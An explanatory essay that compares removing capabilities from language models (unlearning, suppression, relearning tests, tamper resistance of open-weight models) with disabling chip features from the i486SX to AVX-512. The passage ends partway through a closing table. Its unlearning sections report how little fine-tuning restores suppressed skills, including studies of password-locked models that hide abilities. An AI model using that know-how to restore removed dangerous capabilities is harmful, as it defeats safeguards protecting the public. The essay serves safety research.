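# Removing a capability from model weights and disabling a feature in silicon: how durable each is, from the i486SX to machine unlearning

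## What does it mean to take a capability out of a trained model?

Capability removal is the attempt to make a trained AI model unable to do a particular thing while leaving its other abilities intact. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have reason to want this because a model trained on biology text can also learn things that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer who wants the model to know biology without that dangerous knowledge has to hide the knowledge, remove it after training or keep it out of the training data. Procedures meant to remove specified knowledge or skills from a trained model while keeping the rest are usually called unlearning.

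Intel faced a similar choice in 1991 with the i486SX, a processor whose floating-point unit (the circuit for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) was disabled in early versions and left out of later ones. A buyer running ordinary software could not tell the two versions apart, and someone using a model in ordinary ways cannot tell whether a dangerous skill has been removed or only disabled. Which removals last when someone trains the model further, and how far does the comparison with silicon hold?

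### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Even a small experimental language model has a hundred million of them. A language model's input is text cut into tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next.

Training sets the weights by trial and correction. The network produces probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that follows in the text. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain the loss as a measure of compression: it is the number of bits needed to write down the right token using the model's predictions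 as the code. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token at 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The program then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss, and makes those changes. Training repeats this step over billions of tokens. A model that ends with a low loss on Korean text has, in a workable sense, learned Korean.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, resumed on a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant that refuses certain requests. But fine-tuning can serve other purposes too, and anyone who can run it can push the weights back toward answering those requests.

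### Why knowledge has no labelled place

An engineer can point to a chip's floating-point unit on the layout drawing because a designer put it there. Nobody decides where a capability goes in a neural network's weights. Training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, and any arrangement that lowers it is acceptable.

Single neurons (a network's elementary units) often respond to several unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reverse-engineering networks. Concepts seem to correspond better to directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Two dimensions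 can hold red at (1,0) and blue at (0,1) without overlap, but a third colour has to share the axes those two already use. Erasing an axis then damages more than one colour. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, because neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

In practice, nobody has a map of which weights hold which knowledge. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got round this by planting knowledge in weights they had chosen. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing synthetic dataset, divided the people into six groups, and trained language models so that each group's details could alter only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Then they ran standard unlearning methods and checked which weights changed. Their score is the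 chance that a randomly picked weight holding the target facts was changed more than a randomly picked weight that doesn't hold them, so 0.5 means indiscriminate editing. On email addresses in the smaller model, the method that best suppressed the facts scored 0.515, which means its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored them.

Boglioni and colleagues also gave a very simple method the true map of where the knowledge was stored. It scored 0.915. They later trained the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would resurface, and this version revealed the fewest. The map gave no such advantage for phone and licence numbers. The address result suggests that knowing the location helps, as it does on a chip, though the location here was an artefact of the experiment. In an ordinary model, the knowledge may not sit in any compact set of weights.

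### What a model does and what it can do

A model's behaviour is what it does by default when someone types a request. This can differ greatly from its capability, which is what it can do under the best available elicitation, including clever prompting and some further training. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. To study the problem, the researchers built models that perform a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

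Closing the gap takes surprisingly little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights in pretrained models recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95 per cent. So few weights cannot hold a new skill of any size, so the more natural reading is that the model already had the skill and the training supplied a way to reach it. In *Bits That Count*, a related study, a single training example was sometimes enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a skill the model lacked took orders of magnitude more information.

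Neither study examined models from which someone had tried to remove a capability. They are still relevant to removal because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical initial scores. A model that fails a test may therefore lack the skill or have it in a form that the test didn't elicit.

### Suppressed, removed, never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give a toy example in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and then set out to remove its Korean. The Korean documents are the forget set, representing what the model should lose, and the English documents are the retain set, representing what it should keep. Lee and colleagues measured success by the model's loss on fresh text in each language, which should rise for Korean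 and stay the same for English.

Suppose a developer changes a trained model's weights so that Korean prompts produce gibberish while English prompts still produce English. If training on a small amount of Korean text brings the language back, the capability was suppressed, and the weights still held much of what is needed to restore it. If restoring Korean takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it, the capability was removed. A developer who filtered out the Korean documents before training would have a model that never learned the language.

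Fine-tuning a model to recover a capability it lost is called relearning, and the amount of relearning needed is the model's tamper resistance. Most methods in common use suppress capabilities rather than remove them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to set hard limits on what models can do, write that training on demonstrations or human preferences mainly suppresses capabilities. They say unlearning promises more, but recent evidence that traces remain and later re-emerge has cast doubt on it too. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, write that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay much as they were.

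### The yardstick

Lee and colleagues call the model that never saw the unwanted material the oracle model. In the toy case it has the same design as the bilingual model and trained on the billion English tokens alone. It supplies the natural unit of measurement:

restoration ratio = (cost of restoring the capability in the altered model) ÷ (cost of teaching it to the oracle model)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the oracle model needs 100 million tokens of Korean to match the original model's loss and the altered model needs one million. The ratio is 0.01, so the Korean was suppressed. A ratio near one would mean it was removed. Both token counts should be the lowest that a determined person could manage, so Lee and colleagues repeat each relearning run at several learning rates and keep the most successful.

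*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses almost exactly this measure, with medicine as the subject to be removed. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the most medical documents out of the training data, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the loss of a model trained on everything. Their largest filtered model, with about a billion weights, needed 0.10 million tokens. A model of the same size that was also repeatedly pushed away from medical text during training needed 2.09 million, a ratio of about 20. The ratio can therefore exceed one, which means a model can be harder to teach than one that was never trained on the material.

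These figures call for some care. Glarou and Jaggi also tested a well-known unlearning method, RMU, and it came out at 1.47, which looks like full removal and a bit more. But they applied RMU to a model that had already been through the filter, so the figure gives no indication of how RMU fares on a model that knows medicine. Nor is a filtered model a perfect oracle, since any real filter lets some medicine through. The ratio also hides the absolute price. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, against some twenty billion in the original training, and a capability that comes back for that much text is not well protected whatever the ratio. (Part of the drop in loss may reflect nothing deeper than getting used to how medical papers are written.)

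For the largest commercial models the calculation stays hypothetical, because training the oracle would mean paying for the whole training run again. For some capabilities there may be no oracle to train, because, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), a very general skill can arise from many different kinds of example, with no definable portion of the data to leave out. The data behind persuasion, for example, would be much harder to identify than the data behind Korean.

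### Who can train the model further

Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and alter. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor and filter what goes in and out, and can patch or withdraw the model if a suppressed skill reappears. None of this works once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that there is no way to roll back all the copies already in circulation, and they describe arbitrary modification by later users as the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Any protection must therefore be in the weights and survive fine-tuning by strangers. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that existing safeguards of this sort consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

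Hosted models are less exposed, but some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the customer then uses the altered model without holding the weights. The company can still screen the examples and monitor the result, but a customer could undo a suppression by accident, using examples that might not look suspicious. Siddiqui and colleagues list accidental as well as deliberate re-emergence among the failures of unlearning, and in the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues, the training that brought back forgotten addresses contained none of those addresses.

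### The other meaning of unlearning

"Unlearning" also has an older sense, which concerns privacy. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 for systems that can forget particular data and everything derived from them. Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which lets people ask for their data to be deleted. In this sense, the goal is a model equivalent to one trained without those people's records.

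Triantafillou and colleagues compare the two aims. A(D) is the model that training procedure A produces from data D, and S is the forget set. The privacy aim is to turn A(D) into a model indistinguishable from A(D without S). The capability aim is to reach A(D without S*), where S* is every example of the capability in the data and S is only a sample of those examples. If a Korean blogger asks for the deletion of forty posts, a model retrained without them would speak Korean as well as before. A perfect deletion would therefore leave the model's Korean intact, which would be a total failure for someone trying to remove the language. The deletion might not change the model at all if it had never memorised anything specific to those posts.

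The tests differ accordingly. A standard privacy check measures whether an outsider can tell that a given document was in the training data, and a model could pass it on all forty posts while remaining fluent. Researchers disagree about the terms. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should be reserved for the privacy sense, and they would classify most work on dangerous knowledge as suppression, editing or refusal. Triantafillou and colleagues would instead reserve "unlearning" for whole concepts and call the privacy task "untraining".

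Yoon and colleagues' strict definition has something useful for dangerous capabilities. In its exact form, it requires the weights to follow the same statistical distribution as those of a retrained model, so relearning the capability would take the same effort in both cases. The looser versions allow a comparison of outputs alone, which doesn't establish how much effort it would take to bring the capability back.

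## How was the i486SX's floating-point unit disabled, and could it be turned back on?

Intel disabled the i486SX's floating-point unit (FPU) with a bond wire, one of the thin metal wires that connect a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) to the package around it. Popular accounts usually describe a blown fuse or a laser cut instead. There is no known documented case of anyone turning an i486SX's own FPU back on. Most of the evidence about the wire comes from one former Intel engineer writing more than twenty years later, so it matters which parts other people have been able to check.

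### Why Intel wanted a cheaper 486

Before the 486, a PC's main processor handled only whole numbers. Fast arithmetic on fractions required a second chip, a maths coprocessor, which cost several hundred dollars. Most people didn't buy one. As OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* explains, software companies therefore wrote programs that could run without a coprocessor, which gave buyers even less reason to get one. The original 486 of 1989, later called the 486DX, put the floating-point unit (FPU) on the same die as the processor, and many of its buyers paid for a circuit that their software rarely used.

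Meanwhile, Intel had lost its monopoly on the 386. Slater (1992), in *Proliferation of 386/486-Compatible Microprocessors to Accelerate in ’92*, reported that AMD shipped more than two million 386 chips in 1991, a million in the last quarter alone. AMD's chips did the same work per clock cycle as Intel's but ran at up to 40 MHz. Intel had stopped at 33 MHz because it wanted customers to move to the 486. But a 40 MHz 386 compared quite well with a 25 MHz 486 that cost much more, according to OS/2 Museum's *Intel OverDrive Part I*.

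Intel needed a 486 that could compete with AMD on price, but it didn't want to cut the price of the 486DX. In a May column, Tredennick (1991) listed three Intel products made from "essentially the same 486 die": the 486DX at $588, the 486SX at $258 and an upgrade chip called the 487SX at $799. Tredennick called the scheme "blatantly avaricious". By early 1992, according to Slater's figures for orders of a thousand, a 20 MHz 486SX cost $237, a 25 or 33 MHz 486DX cost $417, and AMD's 40 MHz 386 cost $180. The 486SX still cost $57 more than AMD's chip, but it was much closer in price than the 486DX was.

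### The versions of the chip

Alex Witkowski, who worked at Intel from 1988 to 1999, was the product engineer for the first two versions of the 486SX. In comments on the OS/2 Museum blog, Witkowski said Intel made the 486SX mainly because of AMD's chips, and described three versions of it.

The first version used the 486DX design on Intel's 1-micron manufacturing process (roughly the size of the smallest features). It differed from the 486DX only in the bond wire that disabled the FPU and the identification number that the chip reports. Intel never tested the FPUs on these chips.

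*A CT scanner reveals surprises inside the 386 processor's ceramic package* (2025) shows how bond wires normally connect a chip, using the 486's predecessor. The wires run from the die to two tiers of gold contacts around it, which connect through the ceramic to the pins. Most bond wires carry power or signals, but a designer can reserve a connection point on the die for choosing a mode, so that its wiring determines whether the chip is the full or reduced version. yuhongbao (2019), in *486SX history*, citing Witkowski, calls the one on the 486 the "Disable Floating Point" bonding option. It was a cheap way to make a second product, since every chip had to have its wires attached anyway.

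For the second version, Intel moved to a 0.8-micron process and fixed some bugs. The new chip ran cool enough for a plastic package that PC makers could solder to the circuit board. Witkowski added that on the older process, disabling the FPU alone would not have cut the heat enough for plastic. The second version still contained the FPU, disabled and untested. Only the third version, also at 0.8 microns, left it out of the design.

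Oleg Kashirin later corrected this account in the same comment thread. Intel also made 486SX chips with no FPU on the older 1-micron process, and Kashirin had opened two of them to check. That makes at least four variants, one of which the product engineer had apparently forgotten. There may be another error, because yuhongbao dates the removal of the FPU to the move to 0.8 microns, which would rule out Witkowski's second version. Opening a few early plastic chips should settle the question.

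These are recollections and hobbyists' dissections, and Intel never published its own account. Anyone willing to destroy a chip can check whether it has an FPU, and another commenter, Pavel Zagrebin, reported that early 486SX dies do have one, in a layout that looks identical to the 486DX's. Finding the wire that disables it is harder. Michal Necasek, who writes the blog, asked whether anybody had compared the two packages closely enough to identify the wire, and nobody in the thread said they had. The claims that this wire exists and that Intel skipped the FPU tests rest on Witkowski's word. His word is good evidence for a recollection, because he released the test programs for both versions, but Kashirin's correction shows that it isn't complete.

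### Were they chips with broken FPUs?

According to a long-lived rumour, the 486SX was a way to sell defective 486DX chips. Intel supposedly picked out chips whose FPU had failed testing, cut the FPU's connections with a laser and sold the chips at a discount. *Intel 486SX Microprocessor*, a page by Alvarado, Fellers and Davidson on a Florida State University website, repeats the story as fact.

The rumour was a reasonable guess. Chipmakers sell partly defective chips as cheaper models, and a commenter on the blog, Richard Wells, recalled Intel presentations from 1990 that hinted at plans to do so with the 486. The first 486SX dies were also the same size as 486DX dies, but that shows only that the FPU was there, not whether it worked.

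The dates don't fit the rumour well. According to OS/2 Museum, the 486DX began shipping in volume in late 1989 and the 486SX appeared in mid-1991. Factories produce the most defective chips when a design is new, so a product made from rejects should have appeared early, but Intel sold no 486SX for about the first 18 months.

The identification numbers also cast doubt on the rumour. Every 486 reports a code immediately after a reset, which includes a model number of 0 on early 486DX chips and 2 on 486SX chips. Necasek knew of no evidence that Intel could change this code on a finished chip in 1991, and concluded that the factory made each die as one product or the other, from very slightly different masks (the patterns used to print the circuits). If so, Intel had decided which chips would be 486SXs before anyone could have tested them. Wells was unconvinced, because Intel routinely alters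 the identifiers of finished chips today, and because the photographed die of an early 486SX carries the plain label 80486, which Wells thought Intel would have changed for a separate design. To settle the question, Necasek proposed re-enabling the FPU on an early 486SX to see whether the model number changes too, but nobody in the thread reported trying it.

Witkowski argued that a fault that ruined only the FPU would be unusual, since many manufacturing faults stop a chip from working at all. Even then, Intel could not be sure that an unknown fault would not spread, so selling the chip would risk failures later. Witkowski also wrote that yields at the time were excellent. Intel used laser cutting only on engineering samples, and laser cutting could not have isolated the FPU completely.

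The point about unusual faults may be a little overstated, since the FPU takes up a fair amount of the die and some faults must have fallen inside it. The lack of testing is stronger evidence against the rumour, because a factory that never tests the FPU cannot pick out chips with broken ones. Some 486SX chips surely did contain a faulty FPU, but neither Intel nor the buyer knew which ones. Necasek allowed that Intel might also have sold some rejects, but there would have been too few of them for a product that Intel wanted to sell in large numbers.

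From about late 1992 the 486SX had a visibly smaller die than the 486DX. Intel had probably removed the FPU, but the smaller die alone doesn't prove it, as many people thought it did, because a newer manufacturing process can also shrink a die. Case and Slater's *Cyrix Joins x86 Fray with 386/486 Hybrid* gives the area of Intel's original 1-micron 486 as 256,000 square mils (about 165 square millimetres) and that of the 0.8-micron version, which still had its FPU, as half that, 128,000. Kashirin's two chips are better evidence, because they were made on the older process and Kashirin looked inside them.

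Transistor counts would avoid this problem, since shrinking transistors doesn't change their number. Alvarado and colleagues give 1.185 million for the first 486SX and 900,000 for a later 33 MHz model. The difference, about a quarter of the first chip's total, is plausible for an FPU. But on the same page they give the first chip's die area as 67 square millimetres, well under half of Case and Slater's figure, and they also tell the laser story there, so their counts deserve only modest trust.

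### Could anyone switch it back on?

The best-known method for turning the FPU back on was a joke. According to FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, the German magazine *c't* announced one April Fools' Day that drilling a hole of the right diameter through the right point on a 486SX would break the circuit that disabled the FPU. Some readers tried it, and Alvarado and colleagues write that these readers then had to buy new processors.

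Himanka (1999), in *486sx to dx with drill*, asked a Usenet group whether there was any truth to the joke about turning a 486SX into a DX by drilling it, having heard the story in 1992. People replied, mostly from memory, with explanations involving fuses, lasers, jumper wires and failed tests. One person suggested that the story came from a mistranslation, since the German *aufbohren*, "to drill up", also means getting more out of a device than its maker intended. None of them described a 486SX that had gained a working FPU.

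Any real attempt to turn the FPU back on would have to start with opening the package and changing the wiring inside, and even that might not be enough. Chuck, a contributor to a classic-computing mailing list, recalled in 2006 that two of the FPU's error-handling signals had no connection to the outside on the 486SX. Wells made a similar point about plastic packages and doubted that they could supply the power an FPU needs. The missing error signals may not stop the FPU from being usable, because most programs that use an FPU set it to continue after an error, as Necasek noted in another context. Even with the wiring changed, the FPU might be one of the faulty ones.

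Owners also had little to gain from re-enabling the unit. At May 1991 prices, success would have saved $330, the difference between a 486SX and a 486DX, and failure would have cost a $258 processor. By early 1992 the saving had fallen to about $180. Perhaps a well-equipped laboratory could have done it in an afternoon, but it could also have afforded a 486DX. The lack of successful cases is therefore weak evidence that re-enabling the unit was impossible.

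### The official upgrade

Intel did sell 486SX owners a way to get an FPU. It left the one they already had switched off.

Intel recommended that PC makers fit a second, empty socket, which it called the Performance Upgrade Socket. The owner could plug a 487SX, sold as a maths coprocessor, into this socket. The 487SX was a complete 486DX, with its own processor and FPU. Once it was installed, a signal made the original 486SX disconnect from the bus, the set of shared connections to memory and the rest of the machine. The 487SX then ran everything, and the machine was indistinguishable to software from one with an ordinary 486DX.

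Many accounts go wrong over the pins. A standard 486 had 168 and the 487SX had 169, and the usual story is that the extra pin shut down the old processor. As the OS/2 Museum article on upgrades explains, the extra pin had no electrical function. It was there to stop people from putting the chip in the wrong way round, a likely mistake now that Intel was selling processors to the public. The shut-off signal used one of the standard 168 pins. (The blog calls this pin NC# in one article and UP#, for "upgrade present", in the other.)

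At Tredennick's prices, someone who bought a 486SX and later added a 487SX spent $1,057 to get what a $588 486DX would have provided. The machine then held two FPUs, one of them permanently off, and a working 486SX that sat idle. Robert Collins, whom yuhongbao quotes, thought Intel called the 487SX a coprocessor because coprocessors earned higher margins than processors. Alvarado, Fellers and Davidson, in *Intel 487SX Math Coprocessor*, guess that Intel required the old chip to stay in the machine so that nobody could reuse it elsewhere. They also report that Intel admitted the 487SX would work in some PCs with the 486SX removed, but would not guarantee it. FOLDOC says the 486SX stayed in some machines because it was soldered down and hard to remove.

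The 487SX sold poorly. Most people who had bought a 486SX because they didn't need an FPU still didn't need one a year later. From mid-1992 Intel used the same socket for its OverDrive processors, which were complete 486s with an FPU and a doubled internal clock speed. Like the 487SX, they took over from the 486SX.

### Floating-point arithmetic without an FPU

A 486SX could still multiply and add fractions, because any processor that can handle whole numbers can do floating-point arithmetic, including rounding the result. A floating-point number consists of two whole numbers, one for the digits and one for the power of two that scales them. For example, 6.5 is 13 × 2⁻¹, and 0.75 is 3 × 2⁻². To multiply them, a program multiplies the digits (13 × 3 = 39) and adds the powers (−1 − 2 = −3), which gives 39 × 2⁻³, or 4.875. To add them, it first rewrites 6.5 as 26 × 2⁻² so that the powers match,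 then adds 26 and 3 to get 29 × 2⁻², or 7.25.

Some programs included their own routines for floating-point arithmetic. Others issued FPU instructions. The processor had no working FPU to run these, so it interrupted the program and passed control to an emulator, software that computed the result and let the program continue.

Floating-point arithmetic was slower in software. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, too many for the 486's 32-bit registers, so the obvious method splits each number in two and needs four multiplications. Case and Slater list 13 to 42 clock cycles for one 32-bit multiplication on the 486, so four take 52 to 168 cycles, before adding exponents, shifting and rounding. An engineer recalculating a large technical drawing would have noticed the delay, but someone writing letters would not. OS/2 Museum's *Learn Something Old Every Day, Part XVIII*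 describes a 66 MHz 486SX2, a faster successor that also lacked an FPU, as still usable in the mid-1990s.

The emulator ran the same way whether the FPU was disabled or missing. Necasek tested two of the processor's control bits for the FPU and found that they behaved identically on the 486SX and the 486DX. One of them, which turns on the FPU's error reporting, could be set even on chips that had no FPU.

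If a 486SX's FPU was disabled in place, the circuit was still on the die, but to turn it on the owner would have had to change the wiring inside a sealed package, and the circuit might have been defective from the start. If the FPU was absent, no change to the wiring could help. In either case, the owner could get fast floating-point arithmetic by buying a 487SX, at the same price and with the same result.

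## How permanent are fuses, laser cuts and firmware locks on other chips?

The i486SX had no fuses, but many later processors have them. Chipmakers now routinely switch off parts of a finished die, sometimes by breaking a tiny conductor and sometimes by hiding an option in a settings menu. Owners have undone some of these locks within weeks, and a few locks that a company called permanent turned out to be reversible.

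### Electrical fuses

An electrical fuse on a chip, or eFuse, is a narrow strip of conductor that stores one bit, depending on whether it is intact or blown. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes a version that blows without melting, unlike a household fuse. The strip is silicon with a layer of a cobalt compound, and it is about a thousandth of a millimetre long. A 200-microsecond pulse of current heats it to roughly 850°C and drags the cobalt atoms towards one end. Chip designers normally try to prevent this process, called electromigration, because it wears out wiring. In the fuse, it leaves part of the strip with practically no cobalt, which raises the resistance from about 120 ohms to millions of ohms.

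Reversing the process would take another large current, which the blown strip can no longer carry. At the 3.3 volts used in the experiment, a resistance of one million ohms lets through about three millionths of an ampere, roughly three thousand times less than the current that blew the fuse. Software can make the chip read the fuse any number of times, but the reading current is far too weak to move the cobalt back. Older fuses made of nickel and chromium were less dependable because they tended to grow back. Kothandaraman and colleagues also reported that other ways of breaking a strip like theirs gave inconsistent results that drifted as the chip heated and cooled.

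A blown fuse usually disables a processor core or an arithmetic unit indirectly, by holding a value that other circuits read to keep the unit off. How permanent the lock is depends partly on those circuits. Gibb (2015), in *A Look at Metal eFuses*, found eFuses in an Intel processor from about 2009 and noted that such fuses can hold configuration data, cryptographic keys and program code. A patent on repairing faulty memory, *Method and apparatus for in-system redundant array repair on integrated circuits*, describes a selector that can pass in data from outside the chip in place of the fuse data. If a designer builds in a route like this, someone may be able to get around a fuse that stays blown, but without such a route there is no setting for software to change.

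### Laser cuts

Chipmakers used lasers for the same job before they had eFuses. According to IEEE's *Chip Repair*, a machine tests the dies while they are still part of the wafer, the silicon disc on which they are made. A laser then cuts the thin metal link between a faulty element and the rest of the circuit. The laser has to do this before the die is packaged, whereas a manufacturer can blow an eFuse through the pins of a packaged chip, even after it has left the factory. Laser links also take up more room. They can't be packed more tightly than the laser's wavelength, about a thousandth of a millimetre, and according to *Product specific sub-micron e-fuse reliability and design qualification*, they also need clear space around them and usually a cavity to catch the debris.

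For the chip's owner, a laser cut is about as permanent as a blown eFuse, because no program can put the metal back. A laboratory could conceivably bridge the broken link with a focused ion beam, which engineers use to cut and join individual wires when debugging new chips. It would first have to find the right link, then repeat the work for each chip.

### Phenom II and the motherboard setting

A firmware lock disables a feature without physically changing the chip. Firmware is the software on the motherboard that starts the computer. It can load updates to the processor's microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that controls how it carries out commands. AMD and Intel issue these updates to fix faults or change features. The processor loses an update when the power goes off, so the firmware or the operating system has to load it again at every start. Reinstalling older firmware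 can therefore bring back the older behaviour.

AMD's Phenom II X3, a three-core processor from 2009, was a four-core die with one core switched off. On 24 February 2009, Hardwidge's *Rumour* (2009) relayed a report that a setting on one motherboard, meant for running processors above their rated speed, brought the fourth core back. Two days later, TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 from Week 51 Batch Successfully Unlocks Fourth Core* (2009) reported that AMD had asked motherboard makers to stop shipping the firmware responsible and to issue a fix.

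Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* calculated that the setting could turn a $135 processor into the equivalent of a $190 one. But ASRock, one of the motherboard makers that supported the trick, had tested a number of chips and found that about a third unlocked and ran stably, about a third unlocked but were unstable, and about a third didn't unlock at all. At those odds, a shopper who kept buying three-core chips until one gave four stable cores would have bought three on average, for $405.

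Tom's Hardware tried to unlock six chips. Three were four-core models with part of their cache (fast memory on the die) disabled, and it restored the cache on all three. The other three were X3s, and only one recovered its fourth core. ASRock had supplied that chip because it was known to work, but the computer still locked up a few minutes into a stress test. After some adjustment, it ran for an hour without an error. Another X3 with the same production week and revision code never showed a fourth core. Owners reported a higher success rate, about 70 per cent, according to Azizisearch's *Phenom II*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The article warns that self-reporting probably biased these reports.

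AMD had little control over unlocking. It told Tom's Hardware that it had no plans to stop enthusiasts, but one motherboard maker said AMD was pressing it to update its firmware immediately. The newer microcode did block the method. Tom's Hardware found that recently updated Asus and Gigabyte boards no longer unlocked cores, while the ASRock board, still on its original firmware, did. AMD then dropped the feature behind the setting from its next generation of motherboard chips. Angelini reported in *Meet Zosma* that by 2010 Asus, ASRock and others had found different ways to unlock cores.

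### Why a re-enabled unit may be faulty

Motherboard makers at a trade show told Tom's Hardware that unlocking disabled AMD cores was safe. Tom's Hardware disagreed in *Unlocking AMD CPU Cores Safe Say Mobo Makers*, arguing that AMD had disabled these cores because they failed factory tests. A core can fail because it has a defect or because it can't keep up at full speed. If the owner turns it on anyway, the computer may crash, or it may keep running but calculate incorrectly. Incorrect calculation is worse in some ways, because a rare multiplication error can damage a file long before anyone notices, and an hour of stress testing won't rule out such errors.

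That article probably overstates how many of the cores were bad. Icrontic's *AMD's Phenom X3 Processors*, which covers the previous generation, reports that AMD said it made all its Phenom dies alike and then screened and sorted them. A manufacturer that sorts dies this way can get more orders for the cheaper model than it has defective dies, and it then has to disable good cores to fill the orders. Some unlocked cores were presumably good ones disabled for this reason. Owners had no reliable way to tell whether theirs were, and according to Tom's Hardware, neither did companies that had tested dozens of processors.

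(AMD also said that it could "fuse off" parts of those earlier dies. If the Phenom II worked the same way, the motherboard setting must have got around the value in the fuse, since it could hardly have repaired the fuse itself.)

A disabled core can also work but limit how fast the chip runs. ASRock told Angelini that six of its 16 samples of a later AMD chip, sold with four cores, would run with all six cores on the die enabled. Angelini's sample, which ASRock had picked because it unlocked reliably, ran at 3.9 GHz with four cores but had to be slowed to 3.6 GHz with six to avoid crashing as Windows loaded.

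If an owner had somehow restored an i486SX's untested FPU, it would have been as likely to work as any other untested FPU from the factory, and more likely than a disabled AMD core, which AMD might have rejected.

### Intel's paid unlocks

In 2010 Intel began selling codes that unlocked disabled processor features. *Intel release CPU upgrade cards* (Goodhead, 2010) describes a $50 card for the Pentium G6951, a processor sold with 1 MB of its 4 MB of cache switched off, along with hyperthreading (a way for one core to run two streams of instructions at once). The buyer entered the card's code into an Intel program, and both features worked after a restart. According to eWeek, Intel officials presented this as greater choice for customers. The service started as a small pilot in parts of Canada, the Netherlands, Spain and the US (Ubergizmo, *Intel Processor Performance Upgrade Card Boosts Your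 Chip For $50*, 2010). Intel added cards for three more processors in 2011 and ended the service that year.

The idea came back for servers, and Box (2022), in *[PATCH 0/3] Intel Software Defined Silicon*, set out the Linux software for it. The owner loads a certificate into permanent memory inside the processor, followed by a licence for a particular feature. The processor's circuits use the certificate to check that the licence is genuine, and change the configuration only if it is. Because the hardware does the check, an owner who hadn't paid would not get past it by choosing different motherboard firmware, which did work on the Phenom II.

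Intel later renamed the scheme On Demand and offered it on its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon server processors. Intel explained that customers could pay once or according to use, mostly for accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular jobs such as moving data. Many customers resented paying to switch on circuits that were already in a processor they had bought. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and took most of the documents off its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the scheme.

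A licence lock is easy to undo as long as the manufacturer sells licences. If Intel stops issuing them, any feature the chip's owner hasn't already paid for will stay off, even though Intel designed the lock to be opened.

### AVX-512 on Alder Lake

Intel's Alder Lake processors had several kinds of lock on AVX-512 over about six months. AVX-512 is a set of instructions that work on 512 bits of data at once, which speeds up tasks such as video encoding and scientific calculation. Alder Lake combines fast cores with smaller, more efficient ones, and only the fast cores have the AVX-512 circuits. A program that used these instructions on an efficient core would hit a critical error, so Intel decided not to offer them on either type of core. In August 2021, AnandTech's *Instruction Sets* reported that Intel would physically fuse the feature off.

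When the processors went on sale that November, Cutress and Frumusanu (2021) found in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* that an Asus motherboard had a menu option for AVX-512, which worked when the efficient cores were turned off. They concluded that Intel had only hidden the option in the firmware it gives to motherboard makers, some of whom had found it. Unnamed sources also told them that Intel had dropped AVX-512 from the list of planned features and so no longer had to validate it for these processors. Owners who turned it on may therefore have been using circuits that Intel hadn't validated for retail sale, though Intel planned to use the same core design, with AVX-512 supported, in its next server chips.

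In January 2022 Intel issued microcode that blocked AVX-512 on Alder Lake chips. Klotz, in *Intel BIOS Updates Officially Disable Alder Lake's AVX-512 Capabilities*, described an MSI motherboard whose menu still showed the AVX-512 option after the update, though it no longer did anything. Owners who kept their old firmware kept AVX-512. According to Tom's Hardware's *MSI Re-Enables AVX-512 Support on Alder Lake CPUs*, MSI soon restored the feature by releasing firmware that let people choose which microcode to load. In Launchpad's *intel-microcode update disables AVX-512 on Alder Lake* (2022), a user of the Linux system Ubuntu complained that a routine software update had removed the feature, and asked for a way to stop the new microcode from loading at startup.

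Intel then began fusing off AVX-512 in production, as it had originally said it would. It had announced the change by 3 March 2022, when TechPowerUp published *Intel is Now Fusing Off AVX-512 support in Alder Lake CPUs* (2022). Intel acknowledges on its support page that "certain early Alder Lake desktop products" left the factory without the blown fuse. The change did not affect those chips, and TechPowerUp suggested that they might become collectors' items. On a chip with the fuse blown, changing the microcode no longer restores AVX-512.

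### A ranking by what restoration needs

These locks can be ranked by what an owner would need to restore the feature. The cost figures below exclude the owner's time.

| What restoration needs | Examples | Cost and likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | Phenom II cores; AVX-512 on early Alder Lake chips | Nothing, with the right motherboard and firmware. The unit may be defective or unvalidated. |
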